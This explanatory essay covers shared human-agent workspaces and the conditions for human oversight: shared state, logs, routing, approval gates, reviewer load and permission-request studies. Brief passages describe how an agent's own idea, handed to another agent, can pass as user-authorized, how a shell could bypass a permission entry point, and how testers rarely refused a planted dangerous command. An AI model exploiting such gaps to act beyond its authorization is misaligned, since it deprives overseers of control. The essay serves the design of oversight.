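# Shared workspaces for people and AI agents: what human control requires

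## What is a shared workspace for people and agents?

A shared workspace for people and AI agents, also called a coordination space, is a software environment in which several people and one or more agents read and change the same record of their joint work. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, code editor, or database connection, to carry out tasks over several steps, with some freedom in how it does so. The record, called the *shared state*, consists of the goals, the plan, the tasks and their owners, the decisions so far, the results, and the current status of each. It may be kept on a task board, in documents, in a chat channel, or in a mixture of these.

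A dashboard on which managers watch agents work is not a shared workspace, because the managers cannot change anything there. A report that one person writes with a chatbot and then emails to colleagues is not one either, because if they correct the text, the chatbot keeps working from the old version.

The usual point of comparison is the private chat between one person and one AI system, which Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes as "single-player" work. Control comes almost free in a simple chat. The person wrote every instruction, the transcript holds nearly everything that has happened, and the system stops after each reply and waits. To change course, the person types the next message. (This is less true of a chat in which an agent works alone for hours, but even there one person gave the order and the same person waits for the result.)

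In a shared workspace, an agent may act on instructions from several people and on entries other agents wrote, often while nobody is watching. The person who wants to stop a task may not have started it or know why a colleague did, and stopping it may break something a third person is waiting for. Much of what one person working with an agent could remember or notice now has to come from the record and the tools around it.

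### Three older kinds of shared record

In AI, the idea of many specialists working on a common record is about fifty years old. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program, in the 1970s. Turning sound into a sentence takes several kinds of expertise, and the guesses at each level are uncertain. Hearsay-II therefore kept all its guesses in one common memory, the *blackboard*, arranged in levels from short segments of sound through syllables and words to phrases. Specialist programs, which the researchers called knowledge sources, worked on these guesses. One proposed words that would fit the syllables on the board; another tested which words could follow one another. Each program became eligible to run when the contents of the board matched its conditions, and a control component selected which eligible program ran next. The programs wrote their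 results to the board for the others to use, instead of calling each other.

A common memory does not determine who acts on it, or when. BB1, a blackboard system that Barbara Hayes-Roth described in 1985, also kept its plans for control on a blackboard, so that it could detect a stall and switch to another strategy. But the specialists in Hearsay-II did not include people, and nobody needed to intervene halfway through a sentence.

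Military staffs developed a shared record for people to read. The *common operational picture* is a single, identical display of relevant facts, such as troop positions and the condition of bridges and roads, that more than one command uses. Headquarters staff once drew it by hand on maps, and command-and-control software now assembles it. An identical display is valuable because two commanders with different maps can each give a sensible order and still send their units into each other's way. If everyone has the same map and someone keeps it up to date, a small unit can act on its own initiative and still fit the commander's intent.

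The third ancestor is *groupware*, which Clarence Ellis, Simon Gibbs and Gail Rein defined in 1991 as software that supports a group in a common task and gives its members an interface to a shared environment. Examples include group editors, shared calendars and Google Docs. Groupware let people write in the same place, often at the same time, and researchers studied how they keep track of each other there, which they call workspace awareness. Its designers could assume that every writer was a person who typed at human speed and could explain an odd edit when asked, whereas an agent can change several hundred entries while a colleague reads one.

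### Common ground

People can have the same record without having the same understanding of it. In the standard account, published in 1991 by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, *common ground* is what participants know, believe or assume together, and know that they share. The last condition matters because if two colleagues have both read that a deadline has moved from Monday to Tuesday, but neither knows that the other has read it, each will still plan around the possibility that the other is working toward Monday. Putting an entry on a task board where everyone can see it does not by itself create common ground.

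People build common ground through *grounding*, which usually alternates between two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it with a nod, an answer or a sensible next step. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues apply this account to AI agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024). They note that people communicating through a computer can't rely on nods, and that grounding often takes more effort for both sides. Brennan had already applied the theory to computers, explaining that users need evidence that the system has interpreted their input as they meant it, and must do laborious checks themselves when feedback is poor.

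Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" between people and agents to mean operational alignment, and they do not suggest that agents understand things as people do. That sense is enough here, because what matters is that the agent's actions fit what the person meant and that the person can find out whether they do.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to fix a bug in a code repository. The agent may miss an unstated requirement, such as compatibility with older versions. It may also fix the source code but neglect the tests, open a security hole, or remove an unrelated function. A clearly worded goal does not rule out these failures, so Bansal and colleagues treat verification as a necessary part of communication. In Clark and Brennan's terms, a goal on a shared board has been presented but not yet accepted.

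The same paper sorts the difficulties into twelve types. Five concern what a user needs to learn from an agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had, and whether it reached the goal. Three concern what the agent needs to learn from the user: their goals, preferences and corrections. The remaining four (verification, consistency, level of detail, and which past exchanges still count) apply in both directions. The researchers based the list on their experience of building agents and on earlier literature. The list is a good guide to where understanding can fail, but it doesn't show how often each failure happens.

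All of this is harder with several participants, since a private chat has one pair to keep aligned and a workspace with five participants has ten. Agents also miss whatever the team never writes down. As Anthropic points out, a hallway conversation gives an agent no context. Bansal and colleagues draw on a distinction by Alan Dennis and colleagues between *conveyance*, which is passing on information, and *convergence*, which is agreeing on what it means. A written record suits conveyance better, because conveyance tolerates delay while convergence benefits from quick back-and-forth. A well-kept board can therefore inform everyone and still leave two people with different ideas of what "done" means.

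### Observability, predictability, directability

Common ground is one of several conditions for joint work. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Gary Klein and colleagues (2004) argued that people and machines who work together need a basic agreement to cooperate, common ground, and the ability to predict and direct one another. In *Coactive Design*, Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014) turned similar ideas into a method for designing how people and robots work together. Designers start with how the participants depend on one another. For each part of a task, they ask who could do it, who could help, and what the participants would then need from one another. Those needs fall under observability, predictability and directability.

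*Observability* means that a participant makes available to others the relevant parts of its own status and of its information about the team, the task and the surroundings. Without it, a person does not learn that a correction is needed, or corrects a situation that no longer exists. More output does not always make an agent more observable. If an agent logs every tool call, an engineer with an afternoon to read the log can follow what it did, but one with two minutes can follow almost none of it. *Legibility*, a narrower and more useful measure, is how well a person can tell, in the time available, what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next.

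*Predictability* means that others can rely on a participant's actions when they plan their own. People need it to steer an agent because intervening takes time. They have to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and get an instruction through. If they can see only what the agent has already done, they can correct its actions only afterward. Predictability also lets people stop watching constantly, because when an agent normally follows its visible plan, a departure from that plan is a sign of a possible problem. Generative models are harder to predict because the same request can produce different behavior on different occasions. A workspace can partly compensate with a visible plan, narrow permissions, or an *approval gate*, a point where an action takes effect only after a named participant has agreed to it.

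*Directability* means that participants can influence what the others do. Besides stopping an agent, a person may want to change a priority, rule out one method, take over a single step, or undo the last hour of work and let the rest continue. In both papers, machines can also influence people, so the design includes agents that ask for missing decisions.

None of the three makes up for the lack of another. Someone who can see and foresee everything but change nothing can only watch. Someone who has a powerful stop control but can't see the work well will press it too late, or whenever the work looks unfamiliar. And someone who has no idea how the agent will respond to a new instruction can't tell whether giving it will help.

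These requirements are better read as conditions on the whole workspace, including people's limited time, than as a checklist of features to add to each agent. They came out of work on automation and robots, where a person could often give one machine sustained attention. Each requirement takes attention, so ten agents that each make their status perfectly available may together leave a person worse informed than two would. Klein and colleagues recognized this problem and included the effort of coordination among their ten challenges.

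### The products of 2026

Software companies released workspaces of this kind in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Tag in June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), a team adds the AI model Claude to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, and everyone in the channel works with the same Claude. Anyone can see what it is working on and pick up where a colleague left off. Administrators choose which tools and data it can reach from each channel, and they can view a log of what it has done and who requested each task. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Space in September, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presented ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate". Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, reports that people edit the same documents but each work with their own ChatGPT. By commenting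 in a document, they can assign work to ChatGPT or to a Dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents. In November, the maker of the code editor Cursor opened its Projects feature to teams. Khandelwal, in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, describes a shared task board and document store. Each teammate has a one-to-one chat with a coordinator, an agent that directs other agents, and every agent in the project can access decisions made in any of these chats.

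The three products differ in what people share and what stays private. In Claude Tag, everyone in a channel shares the same agent, though it also answers direct messages privately. In Space, people share documents but each has a personal assistant. In Cursor, they share the board and the background material but have their own conversations with the agent. These differences affect who can step in. A colleague who dislikes what Claude is doing in a channel can object in the thread where the request was made. When each person has their own agent, the colleague sees a changed document or a new entry on the board, but the instruction behind it may be in someone else's chat.

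Some changes do not begin with a direct human instruction. Khandelwal gives an example in which one teammate's feature reads from a database while another teammate changes the database's structure, and their agents agree on the order of work in advance. TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs* relays an example from OpenAI in which a project plan updates itself to reflect decisions made in Slack. This is convenient, but it also means that a person can open the workspace in the morning and find that the plan has changed without anyone on the team changing it. The companies' descriptions show what the software is supposed to do, not whether teams keep control of it.

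### An example: moving the customer records

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A firm is moving 240,000 customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. Two people and three agents share a workspace for the job. Ruth, who runs the sales department, owns the goal, which is to have every active customer in the new database by Monday morning without interrupting sales. Anton, the database administrator, owns the data. He is responsible for its correctness, and only he may permit a deletion.

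The mapping agent works out which field in the old database corresponds to which field in the new one. The copying agent moves the records in batches of 2,000, one batch every three minutes, so a full run takes six hours. The checking agent compares the two databases and reports differences. Meanwhile, the sales staff keep using the old database and changing its records until the switch on Sunday evening. The shared state holds Ruth's goal, the field mapping, the list of tasks with an owner for each, the finished batches, the checking agent's reports, and decisions such as Anton's to keep the old database intact for thirty days after the switch.

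On Saturday afternoon Anton notices that telephone numbers are losing their country codes as they are copied. He opens the workspace. The board shows the mapping as approved and the copying as in progress, with a pause button next to the copying task. Whether this gives him control of the copying depends on three things the screen doesn't show. The status may be an hour old, in which case another 40,000 records have been copied since. The button may stop the current batch or only keep the next one from starting. And the approval may have come from Ruth, who received the request instead of Anton and had no reason to think about telephone formats.

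Anton's position raises the central question about every workspace of this kind, namely which of its properties allow human control and which only appear to.

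## What must the shared state contain?

Anton's board shows the field mapping as "approved", but not who approved it or which version they looked at. To decide what to do about the missing country codes, he needs a record that holds more than each item's latest value.

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft Research framework that separates what a team writes down from the status of what it has written. The researchers drew the framework from earlier research on cooperative work and from three small groups, one of which was their own team. They haven't yet tried it on new teams, so it is better treated as a reasoned checklist than as a finding.

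### Goals, plans and roles

The framework has three kinds of content. *Goals and intent* cover what the work is for and what outcome would be acceptable. Ruth's goal covers every active customer, but if nobody has written down what "active" means, the copying agent will define it by whatever filter it happens to use. Her condition about not interrupting sales also lets Anton judge situations that nobody planned for. If the copying slows the old database while the sales staff are using it, he knows that a pause fits Ruth's goal even though it delays the work.

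*Plans, commitments and dependencies* cover what should happen, who is doing it, and how the actions depend on one another. A plan can include a step that nobody has agreed to do, so the shared state must record commitments as well. A person needs to know the dependencies before interrupting anything. Pausing the copying also holds up the checking agent, and a long pause puts the switch on Sunday evening at risk. If the board lists the tasks without these links, Anton can't judge the consequences of a pause.

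*Roles, capabilities and authority* cover who knows what, who can do what, and who may decide. These often belong to different participants. The copying agent may have a database password that allows deletion, but only Anton has the authority to permit a deletion. Ruth could approve a mapping she didn't have the expertise to judge. Lindley and colleagues describe two ways to keep track of capabilities. A written description is easy to inspect but goes out of date. Knowledge that people pick up by working together stays closer to how each participant performs, but a newcomer can't look it up.

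### The status of an entry

A goal or plan can stay in the record, word for word, long after it has stopped being a good guide. Lindley and colleagues therefore add *coordination properties*, the aspects of an entry's status that tell a reader how to use it now. They give four examples:

- *Current or historical*: whether the entry is a sound basis for action at this moment.
- *Upheld or superseded*: whether it held up as the work developed.
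- *Accepted or opposed*: how far the people concerned endorse it.
- *Fit for role*: whether a person or agent is doing the job it was given, or whether that job needs another look.

Their example is a meeting with an engineering group. The team put the meeting's purpose in a file, used an agent to turn it into an outline, and had another agent build a presentation from the outline. The purpose was current while the agents were working from it and became historical soon after the meeting. It could have been superseded sooner if rounds of editing had changed the presentation's purpose while the file stayed the same. The presentation agent might have suited this meeting but needed changes before the next one because its sources had changed.

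The properties matter when one participant's action depends on another's, and they change as the work goes on. They can also differ from person to person. Ruth may consider the mapping checked because the names and addresses in a sample looked right to her, while Anton considers it unchecked. An "approved" label can show only one of these views. Lindley and colleagues warn against treating such properties as objective labels that a system attaches automatically.

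The workspace can avoid this by storing each status as a named person's dated judgment. "Ruth approved version 3 at 12:28" remains true even if Anton disagrees, and the team can record his objection next to it. The entry must also show who has the authority to decide what the copying agent does.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose copying began at 11:00 on Saturday. A salesperson asked the mapping agent for telephone numbers in the local format, and a new rule took effect at 12:30. Anton opens the entry at 14:00.

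| Field | What the entry holds | The decision that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Copy "telephone" to "phone"; keep only the last ten digits | Anton can't decide whether to correct the rule or the agent applying it |
| Owner | Anton | A salesperson who spots a wrong number can't decide whom to tell |
| Author | Mapping agent, at a salesperson's request | Anton can't decide whose other changes to check |
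| Time | Written 12:21, in use from 12:30 | Anton can't decide whether this change could have caused a fault first seen at 12:40 |
| Version | 3; version 2 copied the whole number | Anton can't decide which batches need repair |
| Evidence | Test on 500 records, all domestic; no errors | Ruth can't decide whether the test justifies approval |
| Status | In use; approved by Ruth at 12:28; not reviewed by Anton | Anton can't decide whether the question is still open |
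| Who may change it | Anton; the mapping agent may only propose changes | Anton can't decide whether he must also stop the agent from overwriting his correction |

Recording the mapping version saves the most work. The copying agent finished batches 1 to 30 under version 2 and batches 31 to 60 under version 3, so Anton has to repair only 60,000 of the 120,000 records. He can work this out only if the record of each batch includes the version the agent used. Otherwise he has to compare all 120,000 with the old database or copy them again.

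Software can fill in the author, time and version automatically, but evidence takes more care. "Test passed" would have been true here but would have misled Ruth, who needed to know that the test included no foreign customers. The last field is only a note unless the software enforces it.

The author field also needs more than a name, because the mapping agent wrote the rule but the idea came from someone else. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a formal model in which each step of an agent's work has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, which can include the approval state and the chain of callers. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers record agent activity, also includes permission information in what a log may hold. With the chain of callers, Anton can trace the change back to the salesperson and ask what it was for.

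### A snapshot of the present or a log of changes

A workspace can store this entry in two ways. A *snapshot* holds the current value of each field, and a new value replaces the old one. An *append-only log* records every change in order, and nobody edits or removes earlier records.

In *Event Sourcing* (2005), the programmer Martin Fowler describes a design built on such a log, using the example of a program that tracks ships. After the *King Roy* sails from San Francisco to Hong Kong, the snapshot gives its position as Hong Kong, while the log also contains the departure. Fowler considers the history by itself a small gain, because a program could keep a list of past ports. The larger gain comes from requiring every change to go through a logged event. The software can then rebuild the whole state from the log alone, work out what it was at any earlier moment, or replace a mistaken event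 and calculate what would have followed.

Anton can see where the work stands more easily from the snapshot, which gives him one telephone rule and a count of sixty finished batches, but he needs the log to find out how the work got there. If version 3 overwrote version 2, he can't see that the rule changed, and he may conclude that all sixty batches are bad.

Undoing a change is more complicated. Anton can use the log to restore the old rule, but the log alone can't restore the data. Fowler points out that a program can reverse "add $10" by subtracting $10, but can't reverse "set the balance to $110" unless it also stored the earlier balance. Similarly, cutting a number to its last ten digits can't be reversed unless the original was stored. Anton can recover the country codes only because the old database still has them, which supports his decision to keep it for thirty days.

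A log also can't take back anything that has left the system. If the copying agent had sent each customer a confirmation message, replaying the log could send the messages again, because the mail service can't distinguish a replay from real work. Fowler's remedy is a gateway that blocks outgoing messages during a replay.

Replay is harder with agents because their answers vary from run to run. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) deals with this by recording each answer from a model or tool and reusing it during replay. His system, ActiveGraph, stores every event with an identifier, a time, the participant that produced it and a pointer to the event that caused it, if there is one. A reader can trace a claim in a finished report back to the model call that produced it. Nakajima doesn't claim that this makes agents better at their tasks.

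His demonstration, an investment review of three companies, produced 671 events for three memos. No manager would read those to find out how the review is going. But the size of a log depends a good deal on what its designers count as an event. *ESAA* (2026), which logs agents' intentions, decisions and effects, reports a software project in which four agents completed work on 50 tasks with only 86 events. It also reports that replaying the log reproduced the project's state. A shorter log is easier to read, but people can't go back to a step it leaves out.

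Teams can use both forms together. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a toolkit for building coding agents, keeps an append-only log alongside a few status fields that the software overwrites. The log records a user's request to pause as an event. Saving an event took less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash took under 20 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to do without a log. *ChronoMem* (2026) adds stored snapshots of an agent's memory, which let a user return to an earlier version without replaying the whole log but take up more storage.

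When both forms exist, the team needs to know which one to trust if the two differ. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), which passes work between different coding agents, the log is authoritative, and the software can rebuild summaries and search indexes from it. This rule is sensible for the team's own decisions, but it doesn't cover changes made elsewhere, such as a salesperson's edit to a customer in the old database, because those changes never reach the workspace's log.

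### CrabOS: continuing from the same work state

Even a good record is of limited use unless both a person and an agent can pick up the work from it. Usually, when one takes over from the other, someone has to paste in text, send a screenshot or explain where things stand. In *CrabOS*, Yang and Ma (2026) try to remove this step with an operating system in which people and agents work on the same objects.

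CrabOS stores goals, progress and intermediate results as structured text that both people and agents can read and edit. It uses eight types of object. People write ordinary files for other people and a "handbook" for agents. Agents write chats, tasks and memories, and the system itself maintains apps, settings and working data such as search indexes. A task is therefore text that a person can open and change, and another agent can wait for the task to finish or continue from it.

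The shared objects also record what a person is doing on the screen, such as which window is open and which text is selected. When someone turns a page in a PDF viewer, the viewer writes the new position to an object that an agent can read. The person can then ask the agent to continue from "this page" without describing it.

Every request to the system, whether from a person's app or an agent, goes through one entry point. Software there identifies the caller, works out what the request involves, checks permissions, waits for the user's authorization if a policy requires it, and passes the request on. Because this step identifies both the caller and the request, the system can save the requests as a trace of operations. An agent that takes over can read the trace to learn what the person just did. In principle, a person can also use it to see what an agent did, since the agent's requests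 go through the same entry point.

Yang and Ma support the design with four case studies, on memory, awareness of what the user is viewing, coordination of several agents, and operation traces. The case studies explain how CrabOS would provide each function and compare CrabOS with other products. Yang and Ma report no user study or measurements, so nobody yet knows whether handoffs in CrabOS are faster or less error-prone. They also acknowledge that existing programs need a new interface before they can share their objects, and that agents must run ordinary shell commands in a separate environment because a built-in shell could bypass the common entry point.

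If Anton's team used CrabOS, he and the copying agent could both open the telephone rule and see the same text, but he still wouldn't know why Ruth had approved it.

### Access is not understanding

In research on cooperative work, Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon argued in 1992 that a shared database does not by itself make cooperation easier. People also have to work out what the items in it mean, and they do so for a particular purpose and only for the time being. *Constructing Common Information Spaces* (Bannon and Bødker, 1997) built on that paper. A *common information space* is the record together with this work of interpretation.

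Whoever adds an item has to explain it well enough for a stranger to use it later, and whoever finds it has to adapt it to their own situation. How much explanation an item needs depends on what the people already share. In an airline's operations room, staff see the same screens and hear one another talk, so a few words are enough. People who work at different times and places can't see or overhear each other, so they need much more written context. The same is true of a team that comes back in the morning to what its agents did overnight.

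People leave some context out of shared records for understandable reasons. Bannon and Bødker describe a Danish labor inspection office that kept its case records in a central computer system. Citizens had a legal right to see the electronic files, so the inspectors left out internal notes that would have helped whoever handled the case next. A company workspace can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Anton would most like to know that Ruth approved the mapping in a hurry without looking at the telephone numbers, but she may not want to write that where her colleagues and her boss will read it.

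The paper also helps explain when authorship matters. A traveler doesn't need to know who compiled a railway timetable, because the railway is responsible for it, but doctors judge a medical opinion partly by who gave it. A mapping rule is more like a medical opinion, at least until the team has enough experience with the mapping agent to rely on it as travelers rely on a timetable.

Bannon and Bødker argue from a handful of workplaces and do not measure how often misunderstandings occur, but more recent evidence is consistent with their argument. In all three groups that Lindley and colleagues describe, much of the reasoning behind decisions was left out of the record. In one group, three colleagues each gave a different answer to the same question from an agent. The fields in Anton's entry are still useful, but "approved by Ruth" is often most useful because readers then know to call Ruth.

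### How much to record

An obvious response is to write down more. Software developers have tried this on a large scale with *context files*, documents often called AGENTS.md that tell a coding agent about a project. The agent normally receives the file at the start of each task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The researchers gave four coding agents 300 tasks from well-known software projects and 138 from 12 less familiar ones whose developers had written context files. The agents worked with no context file, with an AI-generated one, or, on the 138 tasks, with the one the developers had written.

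Compared with working without a file, the generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others, and raised the cost by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. None of these differences in success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

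The agents acted on what they read, using one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and opened more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. General overviews of the project, which model developers recommend, did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only specific instructions that agents won't find elsewhere in the project.

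The effect on cost is less certain than these figures suggest. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, found the opposite. Agents with a file produced about 20% less output and ran for about 20% less time, on average. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two agents over 288 runs and again found no measurable effect on correctness, but his study was small and would have missed even a 30-percentage-point difference more than 40% of the time. In the attempts he examined that had nearly succeeded, the agents had usually made a design or programming mistake that more background would not have prevented.

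One detail in Khatri's results suggests writing down what an agent would otherwise waste time discovering. The context file for one project warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, one of the agents ran the full set less often and finished about a quarter sooner. This rests on five tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory, but it makes sense because an agent can quickly look up how a project's folders are arranged, but has to run a slow test to learn that it is slow unless the file says so.

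These experiments measured agents working alone on programming tasks, where most of the necessary information is in the code. Ruth's definition of an active customer isn't in either database, so leaving it out would be a mistake however well the agent can search. The experiments also didn't test whether a person could find an error or take over halfway. The results are a reason to limit what every agent must read before every task, but not to keep a less detailed log, since a log takes little storage and nobody has to read it until something goes wrong.

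Deciding how much of the reasoning behind decisions to record is harder, because people have to write it and colleagues have to read it. Lindley and colleagues suggest keeping only the reasoning that people would later need to assess a decision. For the telephone rule, one sentence is enough: "Sales wants numbers displayed in the local format." Anton can see from this that the salesperson never asked for shorter numbers in the database, so he can restore the country codes and have the sales screen hide them.

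## Who should receive each task, question and approval?

When the mapping agent proposed its new telephone rule, the request for approval went to Ruth, and nobody asked Anton, who owned the mapping. This was a failure of *routing*, which means deciding which participant receives a task, question, warning or request for approval, and when.

### Four ways to route

The simplest arrangement is to address requests to no one in particular. The mapping agent posts its proposal on the board, and whoever sees it deals with it, as with the guesses on Hearsay-II's blackboard. This needs no planning and suits work that several participants could do equally well, such as rerunning a failed batch. But the request goes to whoever happens to be looking, which on Saturday was Ruth. A difficult question may go unanswered all afternoon because each person assumes the other will take it. Agents can check the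 board continuously, so they may claim every open task before a person has finished reading the list. Software can stop two participants from taking the same task by accepting only the first claim, but the first to claim a task may be the wrong one to do it.

With *subscription*, which programmers call publish/subscribe, participants choose topics in advance and the workspace sends them every message on those topics. The sender doesn't need to know who is interested, so this works well for warnings. If the old database slows down, both Ruth and Anton should hear about it, and it does no harm if a third person hears too. But a message can miss someone who needs it if it's filed under a topic they don't follow. A salesperson had asked for a display format, so the mapping agent could reasonably have filed its proposal under "sales", where Ruth would receive it and Anton would not. Anton could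 subscribe to everything, but then he would also get a report on every batch and might soon stop reading. Subscription also doesn't oblige anyone to answer a question they receive.

A *central coordinator*, either a person or an agent, reads each request and assigns it. Cursor's Projects feature uses an agent for this. A good coordinator can weigh both workload and expertise, or combine two related questions into one. But a coordinator can also repeat a mistake many times. If it wrongly treats all mappings as Ruth's responsibility, it will send her every one. The job can also take up much of a person's day. Surfing Complexity's *The coming coordination calamity*, a blog post on software engineering, argues that engineers who run several agents in parallel take on this work in addition to the coordination they already do with colleagues.

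Agents in this role also make it harder to tell who authorized a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent hands a task to another, the receiving agent gets it as a user message. The task then looks as if a person had authorized it, even if the coordinating agent came up with it alone. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, when the agent's own idea can still be told apart from the user's request.

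*Named owners with approval gates* rely on a rule that the team sets beforehand. If any change to the mapping needs Anton's agreement, Ruth's approval alone can't put it into effect. This arrangement fails when Anton is on a train and has no deputy, when the list of owners is out of date, or when the gate covers so many trivial changes that he stops reading them. The team also has to define the categories carefully. If Ruth owns display formats and Anton owns mappings, the telephone proposal could go to either of them.

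A team can route each kind of request differently. Agents can pick up routine tasks from a board, and warnings can go to subscribers. Approvals need a named owner, because a single mistaken yes lets the action go ahead. Anyone who knows the answer to a question can reply, but somebody should be responsible for making sure the question gets answered.

### A simulation of teams with and without owners

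*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) compared some of these arrangements in simulated teams. Each team received data files and a question about archaeology, such as in which century house sizes and daggers significantly decreased together for the second time, and had to submit an answer supported by the data. Thirteen kinds of team attempted each of 38 such tasks three times, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

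Every team had one AI agent and up to two simulated colleagues. One colleague had instructions to focus on the data analysis, and the other, the "researcher", on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. One language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played all the participants in a test environment called Collaborative Gym, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

In the basic version, the participants shared files, messages and an editor, and decided who would do what as they went along. One agent working alone scored 0.71 on average. The average fell to 0.69 or 0.68 with one colleague, depending on that colleague's instructions, and to 0.63 with both. The three-member teams were active, exchanging 6.1 messages per session, compared with 3.5 in the two-member teams.

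Kotalwar and colleagues then added a shared memory and a set of approval gates with named owners. Before starting, the team wrote down in the shared memory who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. In the full version, the team decided which actions needed a gate, and who would own each gate, while discussing the shared memory. To test gates without the memory, the researchers assigned the owners themselves, by type of action. The table gives the mean scores, with standard errors in brackets.

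| Colleagues added to the agent | Neither device | Shared memory alone | Preassigned gates alone | Memory and gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.72 (0.05) |
| Researcher | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| Both | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.64 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.05) |
| None (agent alone) | 0.71 (0.05) | – | – | – |

The largest gain was in the three-member teams, from 0.63 to 0.76 with both devices. Gates alone made almost no difference in those teams, but in teams with one colleague they did about as well as any other option. A plausible reason is that a single colleague is the obvious person to check the agent's work, while a team with two has to know which one to ask.

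In one recorded task about a peak in copper, the simulated analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent didn't have to wait for it and submitted the 9th century BCE. The reference answer was the 35th century BCE. In a session with both devices, the analyst checked the criterion before the agent edited its answer.

These results are only suggestive, because most of the differences in the table are about as large as the standard errors. Even the gain of 0.13 is only about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two averages as independent. All the teams worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. The best team scored only 0.05 more than the agent alone, which is too little to show that adding colleagues helped.

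More importantly, the study used simulated colleagues instead of real people. They differed from the agent only in their instructions, whereas Anton knows things about the customer records that no agent has been told. The study may therefore understate what a human colleague can contribute. It may also understate the burden of reading messages, because real colleagues get tired and have other work. The three-member teams with both devices exchanged 18 messages per session, three times as many as without them.

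### A reviewer's time as a queue

Naming Anton as the owner puts every request in line for his attention. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an idea of how many agents one reviewer can serve. In its simplest model, the average time between a request and a decision is

W = s/(1 − ρ)

Here *s* is the average time, in minutes, that the reviewer spends on a request. ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up, which equals the number of requests arriving per minute multiplied by *s*.

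The formula follows from how long a new request waits. It waits for every request already in line, including the one the reviewer is working on, and then takes its own turn. If L requests are in line on average, W = s(L + 1). L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends in line, and multiplying both sides by s gives sL = ρW. So W = s + ρW, which rearranges to the formula.

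Suppose that Anton needs 1.5 minutes per request on average and that each agent raises three requests an hour.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of Anton's time | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 60% | 3.75 minutes |
| 12 | 36 | 90% | 15 minutes |
| 13 | 39 | 97.5% | 60 minutes |
| 14 | 42 | 105% | No stable average; the line keeps growing |

The thirteenth agent alone adds 45 minutes. If the copying agent keeps working while Anton's decision is pending, every extra minute adds to the records he may have to repair. How long he can safely take depends on the action, but waiting rarely makes a mistake less harmful.

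This model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, has one reviewer who handles requests in order and never takes a break. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Decision times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are much longer. The results are long-run averages. At 97.5 percent, the line would take many days of uninterrupted work to reach its average length, so a reviewer who starts the morning with an empty inbox would usually answer faster than the table shows.

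The model behind the hour-long wait also assumes that agents move on to other work and keep sending requests at the same rate while earlier ones are waiting. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, then works for 20 minutes on average before its next request, the wait with 13 agents is only about 4.5 minutes. But real requests often arrive together, which lengthens the wait. For example, one fault in the old database can make every agent ask about it at once. The exact figures are therefore less useful than the general pattern, which is that delay rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the reviewer approaches full load.

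Near full load, a small reduction in work also shortens delays a great deal. With 12 agents, cutting each agent's requests from three an hour to two reduces the average time to a decision from 15 minutes to 3.75. If the agents kept sending three an hour, Anton could reduce it to 2.5 minutes by spending one minute on each request instead of 1.5. He can do this without anyone's agreement, and the backlog disappears right away, but any damage from careless decisions may take days to show.

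### How people answer permission requests

Figures from Anthropic suggest that many people review requests hastily. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of haste, because approving nearly all the commands is correct if nearly all of them are harmless.

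Anthropic had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, in which an automated check replaces most permission requests by default. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. The test environment is less likely to explain the decline during a session, since it stayed the same throughout, but the testers who saw 50 requests may have differed from those who saw only a few.

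Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, asking people about the plan gives them more influence per minute spent, because rejecting a plan changes all the steps that would have followed.

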